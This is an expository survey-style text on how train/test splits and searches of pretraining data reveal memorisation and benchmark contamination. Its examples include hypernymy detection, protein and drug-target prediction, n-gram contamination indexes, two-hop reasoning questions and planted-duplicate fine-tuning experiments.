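Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, split 70,679 pairs both randomly and lexically. The lexical split kept 28,295 pairs, or 40 per cent, and its training set had 20,335 pairs, compared with 49,475 in the random split. Training held 72 per cent of the surviving pairs. To get that share by assigning words at random, about 55 per cent of the words would have to go to training, and the formula predicts that about 42 per cent of all pairs would then survive, close to the actual 40 per cent.

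Their system, HypeNET, takes as input the phrases that connect two words in Wikipedia, such as "X is a Y". One version uses only these phrases, and another adds the vectors of the two words. The table gives F1 in per cent for HypeNET and four other methods.

| Method | Random split | Lexical split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLQS (compares how general the words' contexts are) | 58.9 | 46.4 | −12.5 |
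| Exact phrases | 58.9 | 55.6 | −3.3 |
| Phrases with wild cards | 67.6 | 62.4 | −5.2 |
| Word vectors only | 74.6 | 63.7 | −10.9 |
| HypeNET, phrases only | 76.1 | 66.0 | −10.1 |
| HypeNET, phrases and word vectors | 90.1 | 70.0 | −20.1 |

The full HypeNET scores highest under both splits, but its lead over word vectors alone shrinks from 15.5 pp under the random split to 6.3 pp under the lexical one. Adding word vectors to the phrase-only version raises its score by 14.0 pp under the random split and 4.0 pp under the lexical one. We would expect this smaller gain if the vectors mainly helped the network recognise words like "animal" from training, but we might also expect it if a larger network needed more than 20,335 pairs to learn how to use them.

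Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan attribute HypeNET's drop to over-generalisation instead of memorisation. Under the random split, the network learned specific phrases such as "X is a Y published", which suits magazines, and "X is a Y produced", which suits films. Under the lexical split, it learned only the general "X is Y", which also matches sentences like "chocolate is a big problem". This explanation is reasonable for the phrase-only version, which never receives the two words themselves. Still, a phrase like "is a Y published" nearly identifies the word "magazine", so learning a pattern is not sharply distinct from learning a word.

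The choice of validation data also affects the result. Levy and colleagues took their validation set from the training side, so it shared words with the training data. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan noticed that the settings that memorise words best then score highest in validation and get selected, and the model does badly on a test set full of new words. They therefore gave the validation set its own vocabulary. Without this precaution, some of the drop in test score comes from choosing settings that favour memorisation.

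They also doubt that the lexical split is the right test for most uses. They argue that in practice a new pair usually contains at least one word from the training data, and that how often that word is a category name is useful information. *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) provides both a random and a lexical split of its 2,616 word pairs.

### New words that resemble old ones

*Hypernyms under Siege* repeated its classifier tests on four datasets using a lexical split, in which the training and test sets share no words. The classifiers' performance "did not decrease dramatically", in contrast to what Levy and colleagues had found.

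They suggest that the difference comes from the size of the training sets. They discarded only about 30 per cent of the pairs and split the rest roughly 90 to 10, which left about 63 per cent of all pairs for training. Levy and colleagues had kept about 25 per cent for training, and the HypeNET split kept 29 per cent. Of the three studies, only the two with small training sets report large drops. The studies used different data and partly different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to read Levy and colleagues' drop as a measure of memorisation alone.

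The small drop doesn't rule out a shortcut. On BLESS, the same kind of classifier failed the test with mismatched pairs, possibly because it had learned a region of the vector space instead of a list of words. "Device" occurs in the BLESS training data and "appliance" in the test data, and their vectors are similar, so a classifier that learns a shortcut for one also applies it to the other. A lexical split prevents the same word from appearing in both sets but allows near-synonyms, just as hash matching misses paraphrases.

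A dataset by Weeds and colleagues limits repetition differently, using each word only once in each position. Classifiers did worse on it than on the other datasets but far better than chance, and the best reached an average precision of 87.3 per cent. They could hardly have memorised individual words, so they must have learned something that transfers, though it may still be the general features of category words.

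### Protein pairs: how common is the hard case?

How often both words in a pair will be new is a matter of opinion, but Park and Marcotte could count how often both proteins in a pair would be. They wanted to know how well programs predict which proteins bind to each other, and compared the make-up of ordinary test sets with that of all possible pairs of human proteins.

| Proteins of the pair that occur in training | Random test sets | All possible human pairs |
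|---|---|---|
| Both | more than 99% | 19.2% |
| One | less than 1%, together with the row below | 49.2% |
| Neither | | 31.6% |

The last column covers about 241 million pairs, and its shares follow from the proportion of human proteins that appeared in the reliable interaction data of the time, about 44 per cent. If we draw two proteins at random, the chance that both appeared in the data is 0.44², or about 19 per cent. The chance that exactly one did is 2 × 0.44 × 0.56, or 49 per cent, and the chance that neither did is 0.56², or 31 per cent. These shares change as the databases grow. If 80 per cent of proteins had a known interaction, only 4 per cent of pairs would consist of two proteins without one.

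Park and Marcotte tested seven prediction methods on yeast and human data, and each method's performance differed significantly across the three classes. The ordinary test result closely matched the result for pairs with two familiar proteins, because such pairs make up nearly the whole test set. Park and Marcotte consider the ordinary result acceptable for someone who only wants predictions about familiar proteins, provided the limitation is stated.

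Their human data also avoid one weakness of a lexical split. *SPRINT* (Li and Ilie, 2017) describes forty divisions of the data, each with one training file and three test files, one per class. The same trained model is tested on all three, so a difference in results between the classes can't come from the amount of training data, though the test items still differ. Park and Marcotte had also grouped similar proteins beforehand so that those in the data shared less than 40 per cent of their sequence, which keeps close relatives of the training proteins out of the "neither" class.

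Li and Ilie used these files, and others built in the same way from six further datasets, to compare their own program, SPRINT, with earlier ones. On the original files, scores were highest for pairs with two familiar proteins, lower for pairs with one, and lowest for pairs with none. Across all seven datasets, a machine-learning program by Ding and colleagues had the largest area under the performance curves on pairs with two familiar proteins, and SPRINT had the largest on the other two classes. SPRINT's gain over that program is therefore negative on the familiar class and positive on the other two, whereas a shortcut through familiar proteins would produce the opposite pattern.

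At the strict thresholds that matter for finding new interactions, Ding and colleagues' program came second and the older PIPE2 came third when the average counted every class equally. Weighting the classes by their shares of the human population would put PIPE2 slightly ahead of Ding and colleagues' program.

### New drugs and new targets

Programs that predict whether a drug binds to a target protein face the same problem with both the drug and the protein. Many recent ones use language models pretrained on chemical formulas or protein sequences as encoders. For example, the protein encoder in *DLM-DTI* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2024) draws on ProtBERT, a model with 420 million parameters pretrained on large protein databases.

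*Multiscale cross modal fusion and cascaded signal propagation for drug target interaction* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes SF-DTI, which combines one language model for drugs with two for proteins. Wang and colleagues tested it under random splits, splits that removed all test drugs from training, and splits that removed all test proteins from training. One of their baselines is DrugBAN, which learns from the binding data without a pretrained language model and was introduced in *Interpretable bilinear attention network with domain adaptation improves drug-target prediction* (Bai, Miljković and colleagues, 2022).

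The scores below are AUROC in per cent. AUROC is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen binding pair above a randomly chosen non-binding pair, so guessing gives 50.

| Dataset and system | Random split | New drug | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BindingDB, DrugBAN | 96.0 | 94.9 | 62.6 |
| BindingDB, SF-DTI | 97.0 | 95.5 | 67.7 |
| BioSNAP, DrugBAN | 90.3 | 86.2 | 77.1 |
| BioSNAP, SF-DTI | 94.8 | 90.5 | 88.1 |
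| DrugBank, DrugBAN | 88.1 | 82.9 | 66.7 |
| DrugBank, SF-DTI | 94.4 | 89.2 | 88.1 |

On BindingDB, SF-DTI's performance barely drops when the drug is new but falls by 29 percentage points when the target is new. On the other two datasets, the results for new drugs and new targets differ by less than 3 percentage points. A single system's cold-start performance can therefore depend on both the dataset and whether the drug or the target is new.

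SF-DTI's gain over DrugBAN is larger for new targets than under the random split on all three datasets: 5.1 percentage points against 1.0 on BindingDB, 11.0 against 4.5 on BioSNAP, and 21.4 against 6.2 on DrugBank. The gain contrast is therefore negative, so better memorization of familiar targets doesn't explain SF-DTI's advantage. On BindingDB, however, DrugBAN is ahead on new targets by 57.7 to 55.7 per cent when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which puts more weight on finding the pairs that bind.

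Most of the advantage on new targets seems to come from the language models. When Wang and colleagues fed the same pretrained representations to a much simpler network, it scored 86.4 per cent on new targets in DrugBank, which accounts for 19.7 of the 21.4 pp gain. The simpler network accounts for 9.5 of the 11.0 pp on BioSNAP, but only about half of the gain on BindingDB. The protein language models were probably pretrained on the sequences of many "new" targets, but not on which drugs bind to them, so for these targets only the binding labels were new.

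### Why a new target can be so much harder

The make-up of the datasets may be one reason. Lee and colleagues count 10,665 drugs, 1,413 proteins and 32,601 measured pairs in their version of BindingDB, which may differ from the one behind the table. A protein occurs in 23 pairs on average and a drug in only 3, so the model has more data on the protein when the drug is new than on the drug when the protein is new. BioSNAP is more balanced, with an average of 6 pairs per drug and 13 per protein, and there the two tests give similar scores.

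The choice of non-binding pairs may also affect scores on new targets. BindingDB's non-binding pairs are measured, but half of BioSNAP's 27,482 pairs are random combinations with no known interaction, which the dataset counts as non-binding. Each of its 4,510 drugs has about three of these pairs on average. A drug with 20 known targets would therefore appear in about 20 binding pairs and 3 non-binding ones, and a model that always answered "yes" for that drug would be right 87 per cent of the time. Removing the test proteins from training does not remove this shortcut, so a high score on new targets may partly reflect what the model learned about drugs in the training data.

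Similarity may also help explain why new drugs are easier for models than new proteins. *MAGC-DTI* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same authors as SF-DTI, suggests that what a model learns about one protein is hard to transfer to others because proteins vary so much in structure and function. Chemists often test families of closely related compounds, so a drug absent from training may closely resemble one that was included.

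Bai and colleagues grouped drugs and proteins by similarity to keep near-twins of the training data out of the test set. They trained on pairs from 60 per cent of the drug groups and 60 per cent of the protein groups, and tested on pairs from the remaining groups. DrugBAN's AUROC fell from 96.0 to 57.5 per cent on BindingDB, which is not far above guessing, and from 90.3 to 65.4 per cent on BioSNAP. On BindingDB, a random forest, a much older technique, outperformed three deep-learning systems that had beaten it under the random split.

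This split discards many pairs. If the groups were equally large, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the pairs would be available for training, compared with 70 per cent under the random split, and 48 per cent couldn't be used in either the training set or the test set. A split that withholds only drugs or only targets needn't discard any pairs, because every pair with a withheld drug or target can go into the test set. A smaller training set is therefore unlikely to explain the collapse on new BindingDB targets.

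### What is a "cold pair"?

The phrase "cold pair" has at least two meanings in this literature. Bai and colleagues picked test pairs and then removed every drug and protein in those pairs from the training data. They did this because the Human dataset has a known fault: a model can often give the right answer from the drug alone. The deep-learning systems all had an AUROC above 98 per cent on this dataset under a random split, but every system's score dropped considerably when both the drug and the protein were new.

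*MAGC-DTI* defines a cold-pair split differently, as one in which the test pair is absent from training but its drug and its protein may both occur there with other partners. Liu and Tan call this "cold-start", and it resembles the new compositions in question answering. An ordinary random split also produces this if the dataset lists each pair once, so a cold-pair test of this kind should give about the same score as a random split.

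But the paper reports large drops on Human, including a fall of about 17 per cent in AUROC, from 97.5 per cent, for a system called MolTrans. Repeated records could in theory explain this, but they would have to be extremely common. Suppose MolTrans has an AUROC of about 81 per cent on pairs that are really new, and correctly ranks every comparison that involves a repeated pair. If *d* is the share of repeated pairs among the test items, its overall AUROC is

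1 − (1 − *d*)² × 0.19

A figure of 97.5 per cent would require *d* to be about 0.64, meaning that almost two-thirds of the test pairs had a copy in training. It seems more likely that the split was stricter than described, and perhaps removed the drugs and proteins as Bai and colleagues did. The only way to settle this is to check the data files for shared pairs, drugs and proteins.

Some drug data contains repeated records. For a case study on DrugBank, Wang and colleagues merged records with the same drug and protein, and needed a rule for copies with conflicting labels. The hash comparison is therefore worth running first, even for a split meant only to keep exact pairs apart.

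### What a drop can mean

HypeNET's score fell 20.1 pp under the lexical split. The split prevented the model from reusing words seen in training, but it also left 29,140 fewer training pairs and changed the test set. The score alone can't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

The SLQS result is some evidence that the new test set is harder. SLQS uses labelled pairs only to choose a threshold and one other setting, so it can memorise almost nothing and has little use for a large training set, yet its score still fell by 12.5 pp. If the new test pairs were that much harder for every method, that would account for all of the word-vector classifier's drop and more than half of HypeNET's. This probably overstates the effect, because SLQS confuses "is a part of" with "is a kind of", and a test set with more pairs of this sort would hurt it more than the others. Such errors made up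 38 per cent of a sample of its false alarms under the random split and 48 per cent under the lexical one, though with only 50 false alarms in each sample, the difference could be chance.

To measure the effect of the smaller training set, an evaluator can train the same system on a random 20,335 of the original 49,475 training pairs and test it on the original test set. If HypeNET fell from 90 to 80 per cent in this run, about half of its drop would come from having less data. Repeating the run with the word-vector classifier would show whether HypeNET's lead depends on the amount of data. The evaluator would need to choose the settings again for each run, since the best settings for 49,475 pairs may not suit 20,335.

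A drop that remains after these controls may not come from losing a shortcut. The model may have lost knowledge that a person would also use, such as the fact that "animal" is a category and "whiskers" is not. What a model has learned about a protein from 23 measurements may include real chemistry. Familiarity with a superior law may likewise include knowing what the law requires, and Liu and Tan's stricter cut rules out that familiarity for the unseen items. A re-split measures how much a system depends on having seen the parts before. To find out whether the system used them badly, an evaluator needs a test in which relying on a familiar part gives the wrong answer, such as the pair (rifle, animal).

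## Searching pretraining data for the pair

Outside researchers can't re-split a large language model's pretraining data and retrain the model. The data run to trillions of words, retraining for every test costs too much, and many companies keep the text secret. An evaluator who suspects that a model memorized a combination during pretraining has to search for it in the training text or a public substitute.

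When the training data is web text, the unseen stratum contains pairs that the search did not find, though the model may still have seen them. In a small benchmark, a hash comparison settles whether a test pair matches a training record, but an empty search result in web text is weaker evidence. The same content may appear in other words or in a part of the collection that nobody searched, or the model may have trained on different text.

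### Looking for fragments

Web pages rarely reproduce a test item exactly as it appears in the benchmark. They may number the answers differently or leave them out, so a search for the whole item would fail. Evaluators therefore search for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, characters or tokens (the word pieces that a language model processes).

1. Cut the test item into overlapping n-grams.
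2. Look up each one in the training text.
3. Compute the share of the item that has a match.
4. Flag the item if that share exceeds a threshold.

The second step needs an index, because reading terabytes of text for every query would take too long. One kind lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, so a program can count them without reading the rest. The list is several times larger than the text. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed version that is 44 per cent of the size of the text, and used it to index 46 terabytes of mostly web text.

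Their fragments are 50 characters long, and a new one starts at each word. They call a test item "dirty" if at least 80 per cent of its fragments occur in the collection. The table gives the percentage of dirty items.

| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 | Next web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
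| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two crawls from early 2025 give very different results for SQuAD. An evaluator who searched only the January crawl would have put almost the whole benchmark in the unseen stratum, and searching the next crawl would have moved a third of it out. The figure for AIME 2024 represents only three questions out of 30, so it is less alarming than it looks.

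Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. In DCLM-baseline, 83 per cent of the dirty items matched documents that had both the question and the correct answer in the benchmark's format, while 11 per cent matched documents that had the question without the answer. In the January 2025 crawl, the shares were 58 and 30 per cent. A model could not have memorised the answers to that 30 per cent from the matching documents, because the documents did not include them.

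False matches made up only 1 to 3 per cent, mostly very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", that turned up in a string of unrelated sentences. Misses are probably more common. The search is exact, down to capital letters, and 50 characters hold only about eight or nine English words, so a text with one word in every eight changed can go completely undetected. The study also scored no models, so its rates describe the text a model could have been trained on, not how much that training helped it.

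### Two names in one document

A fragment search suits items that somebody might have copied, but it is less useful when the answer follows from two facts on different pages. For example, the question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" requires two steps, or hops: Johansson was born in 1984, and the 1984 Games took place in the United States. A model that must answer without writing out any reasoning can take both steps internally, which researchers call latent two-hop reasoning. But many pages mention Johansson and the United States together, so the model may instead name the country just because it is associated with her.

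This shortcut can work even if the question itself never appears in the pretraining data, so the evaluator searches for documents that contain both the first entity and the answer. In the Johansson example, the question passes if no document names both Johansson and the United States. Documents that connect Johansson with 1984, or 1984 with the United States, don't count against the question, because the model needs them to learn the two facts.

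Document co-occurrence produces many false matches, since a long news page can mention two unrelated names. It also misses documents that contain "USA" or the country's name in another language, unless the evaluator searches for those names too. And it can't detect an indirect association, in which one page links Johansson to Hollywood and another links Hollywood to the United States. A false match removes a usable question from the unseen stratum, while a miss leaves in a question that the model may answer by association.

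Sohee Yang and colleagues used this kind of search in 2024 to build SOCRATES, a dataset of two-hop questions meant to be free of shortcuts. They couldn't search the secret training data of commercial models, so they searched a proxy corpus, a public stand-in with 4.8 billion documents. They kept a question only if its first entity and its answer never appeared together in a document there. They also removed questions whose answers a model might guess. For example, the United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is a good guess even for a model that ignores Johansson. After filtering, 7,232 questions remained.

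Yang and colleagues then took the questions for which a model got both single facts right, and measured how often it could combine them without written reasoning. The best models did so about 80 per cent of the time when the linking fact was a country, but only about 6 per cent when it was a year, a difference that an average over the whole dataset would have hidden. The researchers also found signs of the intermediate answer inside the models more often for the kinds of question that the models answered well, which supports the view that the models were taking two steps.

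Scores were about three times as high on a counterpart dataset without the filters, but co-occurrence may not explain the whole difference. The unfiltered questions also included guessable ones, and dropping questions changes the mix of those that remain. A different mix could triple the average score without any shortcut. If a fifth of the questions had a country as the link and the rest had a year, scores of 80 and 6 per cent would average 21 per cent. If three-quarters had a country, they would average 62 per cent. These shares are invented for illustration. The two datasets would need the same mix before anyone could attribute the difference to shortcuts.

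Yang and colleagues also searched for the pairs from an earlier two-hop dataset and found 85.3 per cent of its questions exposed. When exposure is this common, even a good search can leave many exposed questions in the "unseen" subset. If the search finds 95 per cent of the exposed questions and makes no false matches, the true share of exposed questions is 0.853 / 0.95, or 89.8 per cent. The search has then missed 4.5 per cent of the dataset, which is 31 per cent of the 14.7 per cent that the evaluator keeps as "unseen". False matches would lower that figure, but nobody can tell by how much without the real training data.

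### Two hops in 2026

The SOCRATES scores are for models from 2024. Around the start of 2026, the LessWrong post *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop latent no cot* reported results for newer models on a new set of questions, answered without written reasoning. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 per cent and 7 per cent, respectively, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

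That link is a number, like the years that the models of 2024 failed on, so 60 per cent suggests considerable progress. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the questions are different and the 60 per cent is not limited to cases where the model knew both facts. Association is a less likely explanation here than in the Johansson question. Tesla died at 86, which is the atomic number of radon, and probably few pages connect Tesla with radon. Ruling out association would still require a co-occurrence search.

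Evaluators can avoid the search by giving the model facts that can't be in its pretraining data. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test whose prompt gives three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about one of the years. Random guessing has an expected accuracy of 33.3 per cent. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, only the largest standard ones reached about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models are far smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, and combining facts from a prompt is a different task from combining facts learned in training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned invented facts in fine-tuning failed to combine two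 of them, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

### What are the flagged items worth?

For general benchmarks, the usual next step after a search is to compare a model's score on all items with its score on the clean ones, meaning those that the search did not flag. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call the difference the estimated performance gain, or EPG:

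EPG = *S*(all) − *S*(clean)

If the score is accuracy and *f* is the share of flagged items, this equals

EPG = *f* × (*S*(flagged) − *S*(clean))

Suppose the search flags 20 per cent of a benchmark, and a model correctly answers 80 per cent of the flagged items and 60 per cent of the clean ones. Its overall accuracy is 64 per cent and its EPG is 4 percentage points.

Despite the name, the EPG compares one model's scores on two sets of items, not a new method with a baseline. Two EPGs can, however, answer the question about the baseline. If both models use the same flagged items, subtracting one formula from the other gives

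EPG(new method) − EPG(baseline) = *f* × gain contrast

A new method may have a large EPG even when none of its advantage over the baseline depends on the flagged items, as long as the baseline's EPG is just as large.

The result depends on which items are flagged. Singh and colleagues compared four ways of scoring a match. Three add up all the matching fragments in an item, and the fourth counts only the longest. If a 100-token question has one match of 20 tokens and another of 10, from different documents, adding them gives a score of 0.30, while counting only the longest gives 0.20. Counting only the longest worked best overall, detecting a significant EPG in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the others. Mathematics problems are full of stock phrases like "a mosaic with chips of", and the other methods can give a problem a high score by adding up several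 such phrases from unrelated pages.

Short fragments worked better than long ones. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, 68 per cent of the items had an 8-token match but only 34 per cent had a 10-token match, and including the additional items also raised the EPG. Singh and colleagues therefore suspect that earlier reports from AI companies found little effect partly because their searches missed too many matches.

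Even a weak match can point to a relevant source. One GSM8K question asks how many wheels are left over after assembling 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest match in the training data covered only the end of a phrase about 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger models in the study got the question right and the two smaller ones got it wrong. The source may have been the same problem with a different number of cars. If so, its answer would be wrong for the test question, but the solution method would still work.

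### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold flags items that merely share a stock phrase, and a high one leaves exposed items among the clean. Singh and colleagues try many thresholds for each model and benchmark and choose the one with the largest

*z* = EPG / (σ / √*N*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the whole benchmark and *N* is the number of clean items. This has two weaknesses that pull in opposite directions. Choosing the most impressive of many thresholds favours lucky ones, so the chosen EPG tends to be too high. But the denominator is too large when the search flags few items, because the clean set is then nearly the whole benchmark and the two scores can hardly differ by chance.

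Take 1,000 items with σ = 0.5, of which 100 are flagged. To reach a *z* of 2, the EPG would have to be 3.3 pp, which means that the model would have to score 33 pp higher on flagged items than on clean ones. Removing 100 items at random has a standard error of only

σ√(1/*N* − 1/*n*) = 0.5 × √(1/900 − 1/1,000) = 0.53 pp

where *n* is the number of all items. By that measure a difference of 11 pp would be enough. The random-removal test that Udandarao and colleagues used on spoken questions is therefore better at detecting an effect when the flagged group is small.

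Singh and colleagues still found large effects. For the biggest Llama 1 model, the EPG was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, 18 on the programming benchmark HumanEval, and at least 10 on three other benchmarks. For Pythia, a weaker family of models, it was roughly 2 to 8 points. These models date from 2023, but the results still show that the flagged share alone is a poor guide to the EPG. Up to about 90 per cent of some mathematics and programming benchmarks had some match in Pythia's training data without any significant EPG.

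*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar analysis by Meta that used 8-token fragments and a separate threshold for each benchmark. The analysis flagged 52 per cent of Natural Questions, the Google searches used in the question-answering studies, but this overlap had virtually no effect on the score. It also flagged a large share of PIQA and of HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text, and both had a high estimated performance gain (EPG).

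The results for those two benchmarks may be at least partly a false alarm. In the study by Singh and colleagues, a model chose between answers by the probability it assigned to each text. An answer made of common phrases will have many matches in the training data, and the model will also assign it a higher probability, whether or not the question was in that data. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility. More generally, a positive EPG can mean that the flagged items were easier to begin with, and no choice of threshold removes that problem.

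For closed models, a search engine can serve as a proxy for the pretraining data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. They flagged the 13.8 per cent for which the top five results contained both overlapping fragments and the correct answer. They also report an "EPG", which they compute by multiplying accuracy, the flagged share and a fixed 0.4. This formula includes no comparison between flagged and clean questions, so the EPG would be positive even if the models did equally well on both.

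### When the training data are public

A few developers publish all their training data, so researchers don't need a proxy for it. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used such data to test the OLMo 2 models. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions about seen facts from passages in the training data. The questions about unseen facts concerned events after 25 March 2025, which the training data could not have covered. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got 80 to 83 per cent of the seen questions right and 44 per cent of the unseen ones.

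Some of that gap comes from how Ye and colleagues chose the unseen questions. To exclude anything the models might already have learned, they put each question to three OLMo 2 models eleven times each, without the answer options, and dropped it if any of the 33 answers was right. This left questions that these models are bad at. A gap remains without this filter, though its size varies. A low score on future events isn't evidence of a shortcut, because a model can't learn a fact that isn't in its training data.

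Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points on the two groups of seen questions and by 10 to 11 points on the two unseen groups, so the larger model's advantage doesn't depend on having read the passages. It is less clear how the larger model improves on events that neither model could know about, but a better sense of what is plausible would help it choose among the answer options.

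Mathematics gives a cleaner comparison, because OLMo 2 trained on the training questions of GSM8K and the test questions come from the same dataset. Ye and colleagues compared models that had only learned from worked examples with versions that also went through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Their scores, based on 1,319 questions in each group, imply these gains from reinforcement learning, in percentage points:

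| Parameters | Gain on training questions | Gain on test questions | Gain contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | +58.7 | +56.5 | +2.2 |
| 13 billion | +15.0 | +16.1 | −1.1 |
| 32 billion | +10.2 | +12.1 | −1.9 |

Every model scored higher on the training questions, by 2.5 to 5.9 points, so exposure probably inflates the scores a little. Exposure doesn't explain the gain, which is almost the same in both groups. None of the three contrasts between them is clearly different from zero, given a standard error of about 2 points. The test questions also seem fairly clean. Xu and colleagues found only 0.2 per cent of them in DCLM-baseline, and OLMo 2's training data include text from the DCLM collection.

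Ye and colleagues rely more on a comparison between the GSM8K test questions and MetaMath, another set from the training data. Most models did better on the unseen GSM8K questions, but MetaMath seems harder, so we can't tell from this result how much the models rely on memory.

### The same problem in other words

Exact searches miss reworded items. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for these by meaning. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one test problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contain another function that does this with different variable names and a different method.

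They converted all of the post-training data of Olmo 3, a newer open model, and a 1 per cent sample of its pretraining data into embeddings. These are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test item, a language model then checked up to 100 of the closest training items in each of five datasets for duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests.

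The "at least one in 100" criterion can overstate how many problems have duplicates, because a single false alarm is enough to meet it. If the judge wrongly accepted 1 per cent of non-duplicates, the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 non-duplicate candidates would be 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In a check by hand, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent, so a second model reviewed its positive verdicts. False alarms cannot explain the MBPP result, because about 40 per cent of a sample of close matches were duplicates, far more than false alarms could produce. For CodeForces, a more reliable figure is the 28 per cent of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate. Any duplicates in the unsearched 99 per cent of the pretraining data would raise the true share.

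Standard filters remove few of these items. Spiesberger and colleagues applied the filtering methods published by several AI companies to the duplicates they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5 per cent of them.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error. The model's score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused this. If so, the score on the copied puzzles must have risen by about 9 points, since they make up about half of the benchmark. Scoring the copied puzzles and the rest separately, before and after that stage, would test this. Copies were more common among the larger puzzles, so the seen stratum would probably be the harder one, unlike in most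 cases.

### Gains that spread to the unseen half

If semantic duplicates helped only with the items they duplicate, a better search could put those items in the seen stratum. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and scoring both halves. The figures are percentage-point changes from the original model's accuracy on the whole benchmark. They used only the 250 long murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark.

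| Training on | Duplicated half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | +21.9 | +21.3 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | +21.5 | +21.9 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | +16.6 | +2.4 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | +11.5 | +6.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Training on exact duplicates of MBPP problems raises scores mostly on the seen half, which a split can detect. On MuSR, both halves improve equally. The model can't have recalled answers to mysteries it never saw, so it must have learned something about how these mysteries work. The duplicates came with worked answers from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and imitating its reasoning may account for part of the improvement.

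In a more realistic mixture, four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples. In all three models tested, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. For Olmo 3, more than half of that difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated this amount of duplication, which they call natural, from MBPP, whose simple tasks recur across the web. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows the effect such duplication would have but doesn't establish that MuSR scores are inflated today.

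The MuSR result shows a problem for evaluators comparing two methods. If the new method had trained on more mysteries of this kind than the baseline, it would gain equally on both strata, and the gain contrast would be zero, just as it would be for a real improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also scoring a related benchmark to see whether the gain carries over. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, accuracy on HumanEval rose from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent, so the model seems to have learned something more general about programming. Accuracy did not change on the control for MuSR, another set of detective stories. But Olmo 3 scored only 28 per cent on those stories to begin with, against 24 per cent for guessing, so they may have been too hard for it to show any improvement.

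## Planting the match, or breaking it

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half a benchmark and chose which half the model would see. An evaluator who splits an existing test set can't choose which items the model has seen, so the seen items may be easier than the unseen ones, and reweighting or matching can't fully correct for that.

If the experimenter decides which combinations a model sees, exposure no longer depends on difficulty. The experimenter trains two models on the same text, except that one model's text also contains the test item and its answer. Both models then take the same test:

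effect of exposure = *S*(trained with the item) − *S*(trained without it)

The item's difficulty cancels because both scores are for the same item. The same formula gives a gain, with the uncontaminated model as the baseline, so an experimenter can compute a gain contrast by scoring both models on items that neither has seen.

Retraining a model takes a lot of compute. Another kind of experiment avoids this by keeping the model unchanged and altering the test item so that the remembered answer is no longer correct.

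### Translations hidden in 325 billion tokens

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) planted translation tests in the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The main test items came from the 2023 round of WMT, a yearly machine-translation competition, and each pairs a source text with a human translation.

They first checked that the items weren't already in the training data by searching 325 billion tokens of text for eight-token fragments of each item. They dropped an item if one continuous match covered more than 70 per cent of its source or its translation. This removed 681 items from the 2023 test and left 9,491.

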